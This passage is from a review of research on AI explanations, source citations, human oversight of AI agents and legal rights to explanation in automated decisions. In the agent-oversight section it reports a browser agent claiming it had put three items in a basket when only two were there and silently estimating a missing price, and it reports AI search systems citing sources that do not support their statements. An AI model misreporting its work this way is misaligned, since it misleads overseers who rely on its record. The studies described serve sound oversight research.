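Two methods that added information worked better. For mathematics, a language model compared the response with other attempts at the same question and rewrote the justification to point out possible errors. This raised the scores of three small models by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten justification noted beside each claim if the stronger model had judged it false or couldn't verify it. This raised the scores by 0.026 to 0.086. A user with access to the stronger model could also ask it the question directly, so the annotated justification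 would have to be more useful than the stronger model's own answer to justify producing it.

### Whether people open sources

A source helps only readers who consult it, but it can give them information that neither the question nor the model's answer contains. It also meets Fok and Weld's condition for a useful explanation if the reader can find the relevant passage and trusts it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. An answer could include a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the explanations and took the links from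 Perplexity, an AI search engine. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Two of the ratios are below 1 because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the true answers tended to sound less plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than the ratios. Explanations made people accept more of both the right and wrong answers. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

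Participants opened at least one link in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the type of response. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened any and 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer in 37.0% of the cases where they opened a link, 24.2% of those where they had links but did not open them, and 19.5% of those without links. On average, links raised accuracy on these questions by about 8 percentage points. By simple arithmetic, slightly more than half of this gain came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link. People who open links may also be more careful in other ways, so the links themselves may account for less of the gain.

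Even after opening a link, people accepted Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. Each link led to a whole page, so participants had to find the relevant fact and compare it with the answer. Cases with an opened link took 2.1 minutes on average, about twice as long as the others. Some participants instead judged answers by whether they had links, which is a poor rule because a system can attach links to anything. Several wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had none.

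Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Some readers therefore noticed the problem, but most either missed it or didn't act on it.

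### Documents next to the answer

People read much more when the documents are close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues had 208 people assess eight claims. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it. A language model had judged each claim true or false based on two documents, which participants could open on the same page with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the model's verdict, another saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third saw no written explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

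Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The researchers suggest two possible reasons besides convenience: fact-checking may have felt more serious than answering trivia questions, and explanations that referred to the documents may have prompted people to look. But the stakes alone can't account for the difference, because in an earlier experiment the researchers cite, people opened links only about 7% of the time, even for health questions.

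The explanations did not lead people to open more documents.

| | No written explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The differences in how often people used the model's verdicts were small and could be due to chance. So people who read an explanation opened fewer documents without making clearly worse decisions. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so they may have given readers most of what they needed. The researchers had also lightly edited the explanations for quality. In ordinary use, an explanation might misquote a document, and readers could discover this only by opening the document.

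Across the three groups, people used 73.4% of the model's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. This is far better than in the experiment with Theta, but it doesn't prove that the documents were responsible, because every group had them. The tasks also differed. In this experiment, participants who doubted a verdict could ask for more research without deciding whether the claim was true, which presumably made the verdict easier to reject.

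The model's stated certainty also influenced people, who used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. Certainty was a misleading cue in this experiment because the researchers had selected the claims so that it was unrelated to correctness.

In a trial, an early version of the task asked participants whether the claim was true and set no time limit. They concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the model. To study how people used the AI, Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim. For someone with enough time and two short, relevant documents, the system may be most useful for finding those documents.

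The researchers had removed publishers' names from the documents so that participants' opinions of the publishers wouldn't affect the results. Many participants complained about this, and some tried to judge reliability from the writing style or the presence of statistics. Numbers made a document seem more trustworthy, although unreliable documents can also contain numbers.

### Whether the source supports the claim

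Opening a source helps only if the source bears on the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) describes an audit of AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches and write a report. The audit covered systems such as Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and versions of GPT. The method splits each answer into statements and compares two tables, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it.

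An invented answer with four statements and three sources, A, B and C, shows what such a comparison can reveal.

| Statement | Cited source | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | A | None |
| 4 | None | B |

Three of the four statements are supported by sources in the list, but only one of the three citations is to a source that supports its statement. A reader who checks only the first citation will get the wrong impression of the rest. Statement 2 is supported by the listed sources, but a reader who opens B won't find that support there. Statement 3 isn't supported by any of them.

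The audit found that large fractions of statements had no support from any source the system had listed. On debated questions, the systems also frequently gave one-sided answers with great confidence. The researchers used a language model for the comparisons after checking its agreement with human raters. The systems have changed since 2025, so the results may not apply to current versions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation that also found unsupported statements and inaccurate citations in AI search engines.

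A source may support an answer even if the model did not use it to produce that answer. In the experiment with Theta, the explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, so ChatGPT could not have used those pages through the links. Participants could still learn whether the answer was right by opening a link. A model may also misread a document it uses, so that the document influences the answer without supporting it.

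A source that supports or contradicts an answer is enough for someone who only wants to check whether the answer is right. But an investigator trying to find out why a system gave bad advice, such as whether it relied on a withdrawn medical guideline, needs to know what the system used, and a citation alone can't establish that. One test is to remove or alter the cited document and ask again, much as deletion tests do with highlighted words. If the answer stays the same, the model may have had the information from its training or another document.

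In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an answer based on retrieved facts can go wrong. The answer may not match the retrieved facts, the system may have retrieved the wrong facts, or the stored facts may be incomplete or false. Their system answers questions about food using a database of relationships that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. When a user of an early version asked why spinach is good for gout, the system correctly looked up gout but didn't recognise spinach as something to look up. The table next to the answer had no row for spinach, so the user had to notice that it was missing.

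In a first study with five people, the researchers deliberately introduced errors, such as reversing positive and negative relationships with diseases. Some participants showed signs of fixating on the answer or trusting the tables too much. Six food researchers then used an improved version that linked back to sentences in the original papers. They could trace some discrepancies and recognised gaps in the database from their own knowledge, but they could not verify information that was in neither the retrieved material nor their own knowledge. Even perfect citations support only what an answer includes, so a doctor may still be misled if the answer leaves out an important trial.

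These studies are too small to establish how often such failures occur, but they show that a list of sources is an incomplete record of what an answer is based on. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that a research agent's log may record every search and every page opened without recording which page supports which claim. The paper proposes linking each important claim to specific evidence, stating how the evidence supports it, and keeping contradictions between sources visible. With such links, a colleague who doubts one claim could check its evidence directly instead of repeating the research.

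### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

In all these experiments, people saw the AI's answer and then decided whether to accept it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this arrangement is a large part of the problem. A recommendation draws attention to one option, and the explanation then gives reasons for it. Someone who finds those reasons unconvincing gets little help in assessing the alternatives.

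Miller illustrates the point with two hypothetical friends. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you raise. Miller proposes that decision support should work like Prudence and calls this evaluative AI. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma would see which features of the mole count for and against that diagnosis, and could then ask for the same evidence on whether the mole is harmless. The tool could narrow a long list of possibilities but would not normally choose among them.

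The proposal draws on research into how experts make decisions. According to this research, they use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence on each, and good experts look for evidence against their favourite as well as for it. With an ordinary explanation, they instead have to work out why the machine reached its conclusion, which is a different problem from the one they need to solve. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

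When Miller described the two friends to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence that Prudence leads to better decisions, because participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance. Miller notes, however, that those designs did not significantly improve overall performance.

Some experiments have tested parts of the idea. The two-sided arguments in the study by Palod and colleagues resemble Prudence's feedback, and they had the highest likelihood ratio, though the difference could be due to chance. But participants saw the AI's answer first, and the arguments were only about that answer. In some conditions, Bansal and colleagues highlighted words for both possible answers but also showed a recommendation, and they found almost no effect on accuracy. VArify shows a summary of the evidence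 before it reveals the answer. The food researchers did examine evidence before seeing the answer, but the study did not compare their accuracy with that of people who saw the answer immediately.

In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw highlighted words without a prediction did worse than people who saw only the prediction. The highlights were a poor version of Miller's proposal because they didn't show which answer each word supported. But the result illustrates how withholding a recommendation hurts the accuracy of people who are much less accurate than the model. A doctor who interprets the evidence better than the model would lose far less accuracy without a recommendation.

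Lists of arguments can also mislead by looking balanced. Suppose an irregular streak is four times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles, and an even border is half as common. If the two features are independent within each group, a mole with both has a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 0.5 = 2, which raises a 20% chance of melanoma to 33%. A user who sees one point for and one against could easily conclude that they cancel out. Stating the strength of each point would fix this, but if the tool also combines the strengths for the user, it is close to making a recommendation again.

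The proposal also assumes that the evidence is sound. Language models can write a plausible case for almost any option, and if the cases for right and wrong options are equally convincing, reading them leaves the user no better informed. Letting users choose the options adds another risk, because a doctor who asks only about melanoma will not see the evidence for a diagnosis they had not considered.

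## How people overseeing AI systems use explanations

In most of the experiments described so far, people spent a short time on cases that researchers had chosen, and their mistakes had few consequences for them. A doctor or security analyst at work uses the same system for months, has other cases waiting, is responsible for the outcome and can ask a colleague. Studies in workplaces like these can show whether people still read explanations once they know the system well, when they overrule the system, and what they write in the file afterwards.

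Observing people's decisions isn't enough to tell how explanations affected them. Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists an AI's advice with explanations and finds that they overrule the AI in 10% of cases. To tell whether the explanations raised or lowered that figure, the hospital needs a similar group who saw the same advice without explanations. It also needs to learn the correct diagnoses before it can tell whether the radiologists were right to overrule the AI. Few studies of professionals have both realistic conditions and a comparison group.

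### What security analysts keep and delete

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI "Companion" in a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible attacks on the network. For each ticket, the Companion drafted an account of the incident and a verdict, plus a recommended action unless the verdict was benign. The researchers compared these drafts with the analysts' closing reports.

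The Companion's content appeared in 91% of the closing reports, but its verdict appeared in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Analysts struck out the recommendation on 24 of the 40 tickets the Companion had marked uncertain and on 10 of the 30 it had marked malicious. The 69% figure seems to include benign tickets, which had no recommendation to strike out. Analysts kept the recommendation on 36 of the other 70 tickets (51%).

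These analysts often accepted the AI's account of what had happened but rejected its conclusion, so they clearly weren't following it automatically. This is close to the division of labour that Miller proposes. Local knowledge may explain some of their disagreement. Setting up a tunnel, a connection that can carry traffic past a network's controls, might look like an intrusion elsewhere, but it is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices.

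On 26 tickets, roughly a quarter of the total, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report. Deleting it was right if they had investigated and settled the question. Otherwise, a colleague who reads the report later will find a firmer conclusion than anyone had grounds for. The closing report doesn't show whether the analyst settled the question or checked any copied text.

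### Where professionals look

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to test a prototype that gave advice on nurses' shift plans. Participants welcomed the explanations, and those who found the system easier to understand also trusted it more (correlation 0.71). But explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the advice or how confident they were. Participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge. The researchers conclude that explanations replaced checking instead of adding to it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people with written explanations likewise opened fewer documents.

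More information about the options can have a similar drawback. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave some physicians a single recommended treatment and others more detailed information about several options. Of the 158 who commented on the AI's role, only seven wrote that it made them think harder about the patient or reconsider the case, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Other physicians' comments suggest that the detailed displays took effort to interpret and drew attention away from the patient. Seven comments are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that detailed information about options makes physicians think harder.

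*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) examined how clinicians responded to AI information about sepsis. When they couldn't make sense of a predicted outcome, they often ignored it and justified their own reasoning instead. When the AI proposed more aggressive treatment than they would normally give, such as a second drug to raise blood pressure, they often adapted the plan to their usual practice. They rarely considered several viable treatments. These clinicians seem to have judged information largely by whether it fitted their own reasoning. This approach catches errors that look strange to a doctor but misses errors that the doctor shares.

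Technical staff can be even less interested in how a model reached its answer. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts in industrial process control consistently skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommendation. One reviewer with no background in SHAP couldn't follow the section on what the values meant. The researchers removed the raw values, put a one-sentence summary first and rounded figures such as 166.8 bar to 165. This probably made the explanations easier to use, but it also removed the numbers needed to check an attribution.

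Long explanations are even harder to use when people have many warnings to review. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) presents a way to explain warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. In a preliminary study, participants assessed one warning at a time and mainly complained that the explanations were too wordy. The researchers shortened the text, but participants in a later workshop, who considered a whole project, still found it too long. With 200 warnings, an extra minute of reading per warning adds more than three hours. Some early explanations also presented false alarms as real flaws, because the language model had been given only an isolated piece of code. The researchers concluded that each explanation should point to the rule the scanner applied and the path of the data through the code, so that a developer can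 look at both.

### Advice that experts misjudge

Professionals often have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists combine such information with AI predictions. Access to the contextual information improved their performance, but access to the AI's predictions did not, on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

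An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia (odds of 0.25). A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, so the odds rise to 1 and the probability to 50%. The AI also reports pneumonia, but only because it detected the same shadow. If the radiologist counts this as a second clue of equal strength, the odds rise to 4 and the probability to 80%, even though the AI's report added no new evidence.

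A faithful heatmap could show radiologists that their judgment and the AI's rest on the same shadow. This use is more specific than raising trust. Agarwal and colleagues varied predictions and contextual information, not explanations, so their results don't show whether radiologists would use a heatmap this way. The researchers think that unless radiologists can avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

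Explanations can also lead evaluators to follow advice more without making better decisions. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people who screened real submissions to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Some worked alone, some received a language model's recommendations, and some received the same recommendations with a written explanation. Recommendations without explanations improved decisions. Evaluators who also received explanations followed the advice more often, but they decided no better than people working alone and were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a similar pattern in medicine, where almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

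### Checking an agent's record of steps

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting websites, comparing prices and filling a shopping basket. The person responsible often returns after the agent has finished and has to judge the result from a record of those steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this situation with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

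The first study used the existing record, which lists the agent's actions, reasons and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large effects. One participant believed an entry in the record that the agent had put three items in a basket, but the basket contained two. Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

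The second study compared three summaries of the record. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may account for some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong results often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mainly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

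For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the original record and four with the redesigned one. Half the results were wrong. The effect sizes below are measured in standard deviations.

| | Original record | Redesigned record | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
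|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The redesign had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with either record. The entire difference in accuracy came from two correct results that participants rejected with the original record. Participants worked slightly faster and felt more confident with the new record, but these overall effects are also uncertain.

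With the redesigned record, confidence rose most when people missed an error, which made it less useful as a warning. With the original record, participants' average confidence was 5.05 when they accepted a correct result and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so a supervisor could have used low confidence to choose which results to recheck. The averages with the redesigned record were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer distinguished the two. Each average for missed errors is based on only 11 judgments, and the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

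The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the records that would appear among people in a hurry, who are unlikely to repeat the agent's work.

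The checklist still gave people information that is often hard to find in a list of actions. It showed which requirements the agent had been unable to confirm and which choices it had made without asking, such as assuming that a family didn't live in Washington State. No record could show every source the agent should have consulted but didn't. One participant could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

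### What overseers ask for, and what happens over months

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Each of the four groups had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others focused on borderline cases or on the kinds of answers the AI seemed likely to misjudge.

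When the groups designed their ideal interface, they wanted to see what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions. They also wanted a clear account of their own responsibilities, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers. Sterz and colleagues, whom the study cites, argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over one's own attention and actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Explanations mainly address the need for knowledge.

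The other three became serious problems in a term-long study. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant alongside their normal work. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings for 12 weeks, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

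The tutors described the work as repetitive and tiring, and talked about it less in their meetings as the term went on. They couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything, and for most of the term it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback first. They also had no shared standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another.

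No explanation of the assistant's behavior could have resolved that inconsistency. A tutor who knew exactly why the assistant had given a student a strong hint would still need to know whether it was supposed to give strong hints. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to set this standard, and that an interface can only display it. Without a standard, a tutor's written objection is only a personal opinion, and nobody can measure how many errors the tutors catch.

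In week 9, the researchers added tools to the interface and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations and a page for discussing them with one another. One tutor thought sharing cases also helped with understanding the system. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors, but doubts remained about whether their work mattered. The study had no comparison group, the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers didn't measure whether the tutors detected more errors. The study is therefore much better evidence of how oversight work can wear people down than of how to improve their decisions.

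Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's conversations. Faas and colleagues warn that such learning could make the tutors' judgment depend on the system they were supposed to assess. An overseer who learns from an AI how to explain statistics may gradually stop noticing mistakes in its explanations.

### Whether written reasons record the real grounds

Organisations often ask people to write down their reasons for a decision so that others can review it. This assumes that the written reasons are the ones that influenced the decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of experts' decisions that can be used to test this assumption, much as the hint test does for language models.

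In the trial, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make choices between two reasonable options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). The analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had to argue honestly for its option. It also had to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

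Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. An option's share therefore rose from 14% when the agent favoured the alternative to 86% when the agent favoured it, a difference of 72 percentage points. If no analyst deliberately chose the opposite of the agent's advice, the coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured determined about 72% of these choices.

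Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The language models in Young's tests acknowledged cues at higher rates, but the comparison is loose because Young counted traces in which the cue had changed the answer, while the 15% is a share of people.

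The written reasons were not necessarily false. An analyst whom the agent had persuaded that yield per hectare was the better measure could honestly give the agent's argument as a reason. Another might have gone along with the agent to save effort and adopted its argument afterwards. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't distinguish between these cases. In either case, the record gives a misleading impression of independence, because most of these analysts would have chosen the other option, and presumably defended it, if the coin had landed the other way.

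A colleague can still use such a record to check whether yield per hectare suits the question. The record is much weaker evidence that a human expert weighed both options and would have reached the same conclusion without the agent. If ten teams use the same agent and write similar justifications, a reader could easily mistake one model's output for agreement among ten experts.

Deferring to the agent was fairly safe in the trial, since both options were defensible and the cooperative wasn't real. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was also less certain, because its position on that question changed the share of analysts who recommended a given policy by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). However, in an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.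 According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Without the agent, the analyses would have been slower and more often flawed. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The researchers suggest, according to the report, having agents present the best arguments for both sides or ask for the user's view first.

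Asking people for their view first wouldn't necessarily make them keep it. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. But a saved note of the first view would at least let a reviewer see that the analyst had changed sides after hearing from the agent. Similarly, a reviewer can compare the security centre's drafts with the closing reports to see what the analysts took from the AI, whether or not they mention it.

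### Explanations that change a workflow

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them. The process-control experts who skipped the attributions fit this description, as do the nurse schedulers, whose acceptance of the advice did not clearly change.

Their own survey had more favourable results. Three quarters of respondents found explanations at least moderately helpful, although 38.2% had trouble fitting them into their workflows. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that practitioners are sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Respondents also mostly used explanations for purposes other than deciding individual cases. Over half wanted to understand patterns in data, and 52.9% wanted to debug a model.

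Explanations don't need to be as accurate when people use them to find faults in a system. For example, the missing spinach row in VArify's table of evidence pointed to a specific fault in how the system read the question. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) cites Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), who used explainable AI to improve quality in semiconductor manufacturing. An engineer can treat a highly scored production setting as a possible cause of failures, change it and measure whether fewer chips fail.

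The tutors' feedback also changed a system, although it came from reading conversations rather than explanations of the model. The researchers turned its recurring themes into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to keep its explanations of context short and make its hints less revealing. A recurring theme can be useful even if some of the judgments behind it are wrong.

A misleading explanation does less damage in oversight work because someone can test it before acting. If a heatmap highlights a ruler beside a mole, a developer can remove rulers from a thousand photographs and see whether the model's answers change. The test is needed because Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted watermarks even for networks that had never learned to use them. A dermatologist with the same heatmap, however, has only one photograph and must decide whether to do a biopsy while the patient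 waits.

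## Explanations in law and contested decisions

People who dispute a decision usually know less about the model behind it than the doctors, analysts and developers who work with it. They may have only a refusal letter with a sentence or two of explanation. Court cases show what courts required of such explanations once someone challenged them. A single case can't show how common a problem is, and each court applied its own law. But the people involved had a strong incentive to find gaps in the explanation, which participants in experiments rarely have.

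### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness too low. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for automated decisions. The agency replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had sent her a score and said that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

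In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told CK enough. The ruling became final, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already complied, although it had told CK nothing more. She sued again. The Vienna court that heard the case noticed that the agency's information suggested CK had very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

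In an invented example, the agency tells CK that it rated her 8, 7, 9 and 8 out of 10 on four factors and averaged them, for a score of 8. She then learns that the phone company received a score of 3. Unequal weights can't explain the gap, because any weighted average of these ratings lies between 7 and 9. The agency must have used other data, other ratings or another kind of calculation. CK can prove that the explanation is false without seeing the formula, but only if she learns what score the phone company received.

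The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU court how much of this the GDPR requires.

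On 27 February 2025 the EU court answered that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, even if its method is complicated. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court derived this standard from the purpose of the right to an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons.

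The standard therefore requires an explanation to be both accurate and understandable. An invented account would not meet it, however clear, because the explanation must describe what was "actually applied", and neither would a complete disclosure that the reader cannot understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true of the model without showing whether the refusal was wrong.

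The judgment is less helpful on how CK could find out whether an explanation is true. It doesn't entitle her to everything on the expert's list. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The agency can therefore no longer decide alone what stays secret, but CK may have to rely on someone else to check the explanation. If the Vienna court confirms the mismatch, the agency must also explain it. The Austrian courts must still settle the dispute itself, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

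### Scores that people could not check

Teachers in Houston had a similar problem. Between 2011 and 2015 their school district rated them partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a secret algorithm. The district rated teachers ineffective if they scored −2 or below, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of those teachers. A teacher at −2.01 was therefore rated ineffective while one at −1.99 was not, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

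The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) reports that teachers could see a general account of the method, instructions for reading their reports, and a list of the students counted towards their scores. The district didn't check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the computer code than any teacher had. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct an individual score. A correction would have required the district to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

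The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples had been destroyed. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but an appeals court held that they should have been able to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge concluded that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores, and refused to dismiss their claim. SAS could keep its algorithm secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to fire teachers.

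This ruling concerned only whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly from the right data. The district won on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use crude measures if they are rational. The case never went to trial. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district settled by paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing to stop using the system.

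The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted much less in *State v. Loomis* (2016), an opinion republished by California Courts (2024). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The developer kept secret how the program weighted its factors, and Loomis argued that he couldn't tell whether he was being sentenced on accurate information.

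The court answered that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other facts made the scores wrong. If the correct number of arrests had been 2, Loomis could have had the report corrected, but he could not have worked out how much his score should fall. The EU court later suggested giving CK this kind of information.

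The Wisconsin court restricted how judges may use the scores. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Reports that include the scores must also carry warnings that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population.

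| | Dun & Bradstreet | Houston | Loomis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person received | A score and a claim of equal weighting | A general description and a list of students | Scores and the answers behind them |
| What stayed hidden | How the agency reached the result behind the refusal | The code and most of the data | The weights and the comparison group |
| What the court required | An intelligible account of the method actually applied | A meaningful way to check the score | Checkable answers, warnings and independent reasons |

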